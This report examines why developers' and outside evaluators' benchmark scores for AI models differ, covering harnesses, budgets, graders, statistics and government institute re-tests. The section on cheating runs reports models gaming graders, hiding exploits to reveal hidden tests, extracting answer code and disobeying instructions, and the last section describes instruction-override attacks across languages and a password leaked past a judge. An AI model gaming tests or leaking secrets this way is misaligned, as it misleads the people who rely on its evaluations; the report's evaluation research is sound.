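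Swapping the whole harness can move a score much further. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton, compares models by running them in standard harnesses. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data of a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the project's own harness, CORE-Agent. The team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it scored 78%. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The project's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these entries. The fall for Opus 4.1 amounts to four of the 45 tasks, and a second run might have reversed it.

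The team doesn't know why the models reacted so differently. One of its guesses is that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, using a corrected, 39-task version of the benchmark. They ran each of three models in three harnesses: its developer's own (Codex CLI for GPT-5.4, Claude Code for the Opus models), CORE-Agent and the open-source OpenCode.

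| Model | Developer's harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 49 points when both use CORE-Agent, but scores slightly lower when each uses its developer's own harness. Some of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the reasoning settings also differ. Opus 4.6, for example, used extended reasoning in Claude Code and none in CORE-Agent. The two GPT-5.4 runs that scored 94.9% and 51.3% used the same setting, and their transcripts partly explain the gap. GPT-5.4 read its answer off a picture of a chart in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent, compared with 1% with Codex CLI. Across the models, agents that fell back on reading a chart after abandoning the paper's code were right only about half the time.

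A tester can't correct somebody else's score by subtracting a standard harness bonus, because a harness's effect varies by model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found in a controlled grid that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. *EvoX* (2026), which crosses six models with six harnesses, reports that its authors' own harness beat the average of the other five by about 3 points, though the size of that lead depended on which models were included. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test also come from two harnesses.

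### Prompts and graders

The wording of the prompt matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. The research organisation Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls the output's randomness) while running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that spread, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same set-up. The experiment changed two things at once and tested only one model, so it doesn't rule out an effect of a few points. In long tasks with tools, the prompt is part of the harness and can matter far more.

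How the tester reaches the model can matter more than the prompt. Many companies host open models, and when Epoch AI tried several of these providers, some returned empty or cut-off answers. One provider didn't receive the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

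The cleanest way to test a grader's effect on scores is to re-mark finished work. After Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench, the leaderboard team checked its answers by hand and raised the score to 95% without a new run. The automatic grader had allowed a margin of error based on three earlier runs by people. Where those runs had agreed exactly, the margin was zero, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had a second valid interpretation. The team accepted answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset had gone offline.

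That correction was fair to Opus 4.5 but not to the other models on the leaderboard, which kept their automatic scores. Grading errors can also inflate scores. Nadgir and colleagues went through the benchmark's tasks and found 15 with errors and 20 that allowed a shortcut to the right answer. When the grader is a model, Epoch AI warns that the choice of model can noticeably change the score, and such graders may also work less well in some languages.

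### Runs in which the model cheated

Graders also have to decide how to score a success that the model achieved by cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. The rule made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In one task the model concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

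| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which tends to make the estimate too low. If it discards those attempts, it assumes that the model cheats at random. But a model may well cheat most on the tasks it can't do, in which case the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine the estimate, which made the interval too wide to be useful. Counting cheating as success gives the highest figure, but that figure mostly measures how good the model is at getting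 credit.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would probably resolve more of the uncertainty than further re-scoring, though a capable model may find new loopholes.

CAISI has measured how often cheating succeeds. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI used an AI tool to search the institute's past transcripts. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. They distinguish two types. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer somewhere, such as in an online walkthrough. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task, for instance by disabling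 the checks in a coding test.

Contamination led to success in 0.3% of the transcripts for Cybench and 0.1% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where grader gaming led to success in another 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded in 4.8% of transcripts by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended software vulnerability. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. Rates of 0.1% to 0.3% could hardly explain a disagreement between two testers, but 4.8% could explain a small one. The rates are also for all of CAISI's past transcripts combined, and a single model may cheat far more, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

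CAISI's definition of cheating does not depend on what the model intended or understood. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, explains that a shortcut spoils the measurement even if no rule forbade it. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task disallows. If a task's instructions don't mention the internet and the model looks up a walkthrough, CAISI would call that cheating, while a tester using METR's definition might hesitate to. The background page also describes an experiment in which Scale AI, another outside evaluator, blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Scores fell by about 15%.

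### Is the difference real?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 62% of 150 tasks, and an outside evaluator gets 41% with the same model and tasks. Before looking for causes, they should check whether chance could explain the gap.

The usual measure is the standard error, or how much a score would typically vary if the testers drew a new sample of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is about 4.0 points for each party. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 5.6 points. Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, and this 21-point gap is nearly four.

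That formula treats each task as a separate piece of evidence. But if the 150 tasks come from 30 software projects, five from each, a model that can't install a project's software will fail all five of its tasks. Statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With five tasks per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference grows from 5.6 to about 8.4 points. The 21-point gap is still 2.5 standard errors, but a 14-point gap would fall from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.7, which would make it doubtful.

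A paired comparison usually makes the test more sensitive. The testers compare results task by task, instead of comparing two averages, and look at the tasks on which the results differ. Suppose a new harness raises the evaluator's score from 62 of 150 tasks solved to 75, a gain of about 9 percentage points. If the testers ignore the pairing, the standard error is 5.7 points and the gain could easily be luck. But suppose 20 tasks changed from failed to solved and 7 changed from solved to failed. The standard error of the paired comparison is then about √27/150, or 3.5 points, and the gain is 2.5 times the standard error.

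Pairing helps only if the same tasks tend to be hard under both set-ups. In the experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each solved six that the other missed, and they shared only one failure. A paired test would have been no more sensitive than an unpaired one in this case, and a reader who saw only the equal scores would have missed the difference.

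Testers can also use the bootstrap, which resamples the tasks many times to see how much the paired difference varies. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) does this for the parts of a harness. The estimated effect of memory and context features was slightly positive for two models and negative for a third, but all three 95% intervals included zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

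In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical framework for such comparisons. NIST's *New Report* explains that the framework separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error above suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. If a model always solved the same 62 tasks and always failed the other 88, testers would know its benchmark accuracy exactly, but it could still do better or worse on 150 new tasks. The developer and the evaluator need benchmark accuracy to explain the gap between their results, and generalized accuracy to support claims about what the model can do.

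The framework also uses generalized linear mixed models, which have long been used in other fields. They estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and often give narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions about the data. NIST tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The method also shows where variation in the results comes from. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two question sets. On the set about simple tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on any given question, but some questions were much harder than others, so adding more questions would help. On the set about logical fallacies, they were less consistent when they repeated the same question, so more attempts per question would help.

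### A worked reconciliation

The developer and the evaluator now know that their gap is real. The evaluator adopts the developer's choices one at a time.

| Set-up | Score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's original test | 41% | |
| With the developer's harness | 50% | +9 |
| And the developer's token budget | 57% | +7 |
| And the developer's scoring of disputed runs | 60% | +3 |
| Developer's reported score | 62% | +2 |

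The first two steps need new runs, so they carry some sampling error. The scoring step has none, because both parties read the same transcripts. Its 3 points come from about four runs, which the parties can discuss individually. The last 2 points of the gap remain after the evaluator has copied everything the developer disclosed. Suppose the evaluator's final run and the developer's differ on 15 tasks, nine in the developer's favour and six in the evaluator's. The paired standard error is about 2.6 points, so chance can explain the remaining 2. If 10 points had remained, the parties should have looked for a cause neither had listed, such as a server that cuts off long answers.

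How much each change appears to contribute depends on the order in which the changes are made. When the harness is changed first, it appears to add 9 points and the budget 7. If the evaluator had raised the budget first, the score would have risen only from 41% to 43%, because the evaluator's own harness has no compaction, so the model soon fills its context window and can do little with the extra tokens. Changing the harness afterwards would take the score to 57%, so the harness would appear to add 14 points and the budget 2. A developer who wants to promote its harness, or an evaluator who wants to blame the budget, could therefore choose the order that supports its case.

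A crossed design tests every combination, so nobody has to choose an order.

| | Evaluator's budget | Developer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's harness | 41% | 43% |
| Developer's harness | 50% | 57% |

The new harness alone adds 9 points, the larger budget alone adds 2, and the two together add 16, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate gains. An evaluator with the old harness would therefore benefit little from a larger budget. Some analysts would average over the possible orders of the two changes and assign 11.5 points to the harness and 4.5 to the budget. These averages add up to the correct total, but they don't show how much the benefit of a larger budget depends on the harness.

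Two harnesses, two budgets and two scoring rules make eight combinations, but the testers may need only two sets of runs, one for each harness at the larger budget. They can get the scores at the smaller budget by cutting off each transcript where that budget would have run out, and they can apply both scoring rules to every transcript. If the model knows its budget, they should run the smaller budget separately.

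The 9-point gain from the harness may still not carry over to other tasks. If the developer improved its harness by watching it fail on these 150 tasks, part of the gain comes from fitting the harness to those tasks. The International Network wants testers to tune prompts and settings on one part of the tasks and report results from another part they haven't looked at. The simplest check here would be to run both harnesses on tasks that neither party has used before.

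### Which set-up is right for the claim

After these experiments, the developer and the evaluator agree on why one got 62% and the other 41%. They may still disagree about which figure belongs in a report. More runs won't settle that, because the right figure depends on the claim it is meant to support.

If the claim is about what the model can do when skilled people use it, the higher figure is more accurate, provided that the four disputed runs were genuine successes. If the claim is that the model is better than a rival's, the evaluator's plain harness may be fairer, although a plain harness can suit one model more than another, as it did on CORE-Bench. The International Network lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test but wants every model scored the same way. For a risk claim, the right budget depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the expensive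 end of the curve matters for well-funded groups and the cheap end for everyone else. An experiment can measure the whole curve, but it can't show how much a criminal would spend.

What counts as cheating also depends on the claim being tested. A model that crashes the server in CVE-Bench hasn't shown that it can exploit the vulnerability, so CAISI has good reason to discount the run. The same run would count as a success if the test were meant to measure whether the model could take a hospital's website offline.

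## Developers' published scores compared with outside re-tests

The two parties in that worked example could copy each other's set-up and read the same transcripts. Most outside re-testers have only a published score, a public benchmark and ordinary access to the released model. They run the benchmark themselves and check whether they get the same score.

### Published scores on a science test

Epoch AI made the cleanest comparison of this kind, using the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own result. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

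| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points. No difference was larger than one standard error, and a difference has to be about two standard errors to be statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

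Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did publish are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. If developers had no tendency to overstate, at least six of seven would still be higher by chance about one time in 16. There may be a slight bias, but it would be too small to matter for most purposes.

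This method could miss a larger difference in a single model's scores. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a developer could add 6 points to its score without the difference being statistically significant. The standard errors are also about as large as they would be if the 198 questions were a random sample from a bigger pool, although both parties used the same 198. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but it would require the developers' answers to each question.

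GPQA is also an easy test to agree on, because it has multiple-choice questions and needs no tools. Scores can vary more on tests that involve long tasks. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. OpenAI also ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. The GPQA comparison is good evidence that developers don't make their numbers up, but it can't show that outside re-tests would match published scores on tests that are harder to agree on.

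### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10%, as BusinessGhana reports.

The model had changed in the meantime. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, had tested a pre-release version of o3. It said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said in December that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation on each problem. Epoch AI said OpenAI might also have used a better harness.

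The problem set had also changed, from 180 problems to 290. If the larger set contains all of the smaller one, a model that solved a quarter of the original problems (45) and none of the new ones would still score about 16%. In that case, the weaker model or smaller budget must explain at least part of the fall to 10%. To find out how much the new problems contributed, someone would have to run the December version on both sets.

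OpenAI's 25% was a real result, and its December chart also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result. But the 25% came from a system that customers never got. In April 2025 Meta admitted that it, too, had advertised scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers.

Epoch AI had received funding from OpenAI, so it was not a complete outsider. In January 2025, critics complained that it had not disclosed this funding until after the o3 announcement. But its result embarrassed OpenAI, so a bias in OpenAI's favour is unlikely to explain the gap.

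### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize gave every model the same plain harness to compare models from different companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this harness. OpenAI blamed two features of the set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about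 a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together, so its headline result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September, on games that it doesn't publish. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which in Astra's case meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

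| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also cost less to run, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort.

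OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and says it has reached the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize confirmed the score and called Astra a step change, but did not claim the model is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness.

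OpenAI has the better argument about what customers can expect, because its products don't delete the model's reasoning after every step. But ARC Prize is more persuasive on keeping the Standard harness alongside the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, each company supplies its own memory system, and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. Anyone comparing Astra with a rival needs to know how much of the score comes from that system.

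TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Many readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the harness. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead was 55 points in that harness, and the other 37 points came from changes in the set-up. ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard and labels the harness. The two organisations can agree on why the scores differ and still disagree about which one matters more.

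### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a re-tester can download a model and run it without going through the developer. CAISI does this on servers that it controls, which removes most of the doubt about which version it tested. (The US government has since renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

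DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had first checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so the two did not disagree about that score. Their overall results differed largely because they used different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
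|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

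CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. The large gaps on the two non-public tests suggest that DeepSeek trained its model for the public ones. But V4 Pro also did badly on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond (a score CAISI estimated from part of the test), so it may just be weaker at long tasks with tools. CAISI's set-up could also have affected the scores, because it used a simple harness and capped each task in the software and hacking tests at 500,000 to 1 million weighted tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. Every model had the same limits, but they may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

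A second case shows the same pattern. Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, said in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and that its capability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the claim about open models was probably right. The comparison with Opus was not supported by the results on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capability near that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

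CAISI tried to test Z.ai's model fairly. It ran the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer to users, and it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA and one mathematics test. On the other mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

CAISI's scores for the same model can vary by nearly as much as the difference between its score and the developer's. It scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model. Z.ai, the developer, reported 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

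Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3, in August and claimed a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, but conceded that the model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them in depth. CAISI published its assessment of the model's hacking skills on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking but put it about four months behind the leading American systems (Reuters, *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*).

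Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own test. Reuters reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has no commercial reason to overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, but a strong result does support Anthropic's earlier warnings that such abilities would soon spread.

Other testers estimate different lags. Epoch AI's cyber index places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the older GLM-5.2, AISI gives a range of four to seven months, because the model matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. To express a gap in months, testers must first combine results from many benchmarks into one measure of capability, which they can do in several ways.

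### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A score of 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one. To compare them, an analyst has to estimate how hard the tests are, using models that have taken both. In Epoch AI's model, the expected score is

σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope α differs by benchmark and determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

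Suppose a developer reports 80% for model X on benchmark A, and an outside evaluator reports 60% for model Y on benchmark B. An older model, Z, scored 50% on A and 20% on B. Benchmark A has a slope of 2, and benchmark B has a slope of 1.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by the slope gives the distance between capability and difficulty.

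- On A, X has odds of 4 and Z has odds of 1. X is therefore ln(4)/2, or 0.69, above Z.
- On B, Y has odds of 1.5 and Z has odds of 0.25, a ratio of 6. Y is therefore ln(6), or 1.79, above Z.

Y comes out 1.10 ahead of X, despite its lower score. The formula also predicts that X would score 33% on B. If the evaluator ran X on B and got 15%, the developer's score on A would deserve a closer look. The developer might have trained for A, or X might be good at the skills A requires and poor at others, but the gap alone can't show which.

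The answer depends on the slopes. If A had a slope of 1 instead of 2, X would be 1.39 above Z, and Y's lead would shrink from 1.10 to 0.41. In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so the analyst estimates them together with the difficulties and capabilities. This requires a table of scores with plenty of overlap, and a single bridging model like Z would not be enough.

Estimates are less certain when there is little overlap, as with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, and they report a wider margin of error for Kimi K3 than for the other models.

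CAISI uses a simpler formula from educational testing, called item response theory, in which every task has the same slope. It estimates the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and reports capability in points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

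Both formulas assume that capability has one dimension. Opus 4.6 has 999 points on CAISI's scale, 199 more than V4 Pro, so it should be better at every task. Yet V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, one in science and three in mathematics. Those leads are only 1 to 5 points and may be due to chance, but a mathematician choosing between the two models would still learn little from the 199-point gap. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, and an institute that gave more weight to mathematics would find a lag shorter than eight months.

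The formulas also treat a benchmark as the same test for every model. If one model was run with a better harness, the extra points count towards its estimated capability. CAISI keeps its harness and token budgets the same to avoid this, but an index that collects published scores from many sources can't. A smaller problem is that the formulas allow an expected score close to zero, even though a model guessing at random among GPQA's four options would average 25%.

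The numbers on such a scale have no fixed zero or unit. An analyst could add 100 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score. A value on Epoch AI's index therefore can't be compared directly with one on CAISI's scale. Converting both to months behind the leading models doesn't make them fully comparable, because each conversion uses its own benchmarks and its own estimate of how fast those leading models improved. NIST's estimate of four months and Epoch AI's of six to seven may therefore both be correct.

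### Scores that outsiders can't re-test

Nobody has re-tested a random sample of published scores, so the share that re-testing would confirm is unknown. Epoch AI covered one benchmark and one model per developer. The o3 and Astra cases got attention because the numbers were far apart, and a list of such cases makes disagreement look more common than it is.

A re-test can also reproduce a mistake. If the answers to a public benchmark were in a model's training data, the developer and the outsider will get the same inflated score. Reuters reports that Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code from memory after being told not to. It reached correct answers that way without working them out. A second tester who counted only correct answers would have confirmed the result.

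The most serious claims are the hardest to re-test. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks are mostly private, and they often need a version of the model without its safeguards. CAISI had such versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the filters around the model switched off, but ordinary customers can't get them. Sometimes the developer has published no results to check. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers overall capability, hacking skill, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but Z.ai had reported results only for overall capability.

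Governments are building more private tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which developed the test with CAISSI, says that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that withholding the data makes the results more trustworthy. Withholding it also means that a developer who doubts its DualChem score can't download the questions and rerun the test.

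## Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tried working more openly with each other than outside re-testers usually do with developers. Several institutes test the same model, show each other their code and logs, and look for the cause of any difference in their results.

Measurement scientists call this an inter-laboratory comparison. A coordinator sends samples from one batch of, say, steel or blood serum to several laboratories, and each measures them repeatedly with its own staff and equipment. The scatter in one laboratory's results shows how repeatable its measurements are. If the scatter between laboratories is much larger, they must be doing something differently, and the coordinator tries to find out what. The coordinator often also has a reference value, from a certified sample or a more accurate laboratory, and can use it to tell which participants are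 wrong. An open-weight AI model is an ideal sample in one respect, because every institute can download an identical copy, but it has no reference value, because nobody knows what score it should get.

### One model in three laboratories

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In the weeks before, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. They ran the tests on two software platforms, Inspect from the UK and Moonshot from Singapore. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) knew the benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about the model, but it wanted to study the testing process.

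| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. After reading the transcripts together, the institutes traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after correction.

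The standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for only 0.5 or 0.6 points per score, so most of the original scatter came from differences between the laboratories. The UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points, or about two standard errors, so it is unclear whether a small difference in method remains.

Meta had published a score of 96.8% for this model. An outside evaluator working alone with Singapore's first set-up might have accused Meta of overstating the score by 7 points, when the fault was in the evaluator's test.

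SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. For this test, the institutes chose different prompts on purpose. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time writing detailed instructions. The UK and Singapore gave basic instructions without asking for reasoning, and Singapore added four examples. The US score was 9.4 points above the UK's. With no bug to fix, the institutes discussed the trade-offs and reported the range of scores. They can't say whether the reasoning or the instructions helped more, because the US changed both at once.

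Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but every worked example was in English. The network thought native speakers could make the comparison fairer. It also discussed registering methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

### Ten languages and an automatic judge

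The network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore ran about 700 prompts in up to ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, or tried to get the model to break its rules. Members translated over 6,000 prompts and had native speakers check the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems with the same settings.

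*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, though on privacy they were weaker in English. Japan found a much larger gap between languages for attacks that insert instructions to override the model's rules. These attacks worked against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time, respectively.

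A third model also judged every answer. It disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or lower in the other four languages.

A judge can be poor even if it rarely disagrees with reviewers. On one Japanese dataset, reviewers and the judge marked 800 answers from the two models and disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 59 cases, or 7%. But the reviewers found only 111 answers unacceptable, and the judge accepted 59 of those. It never rejected an answer the reviewers had accepted, so a tester could trust only its rejections.

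The judge's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the password as kept secret.

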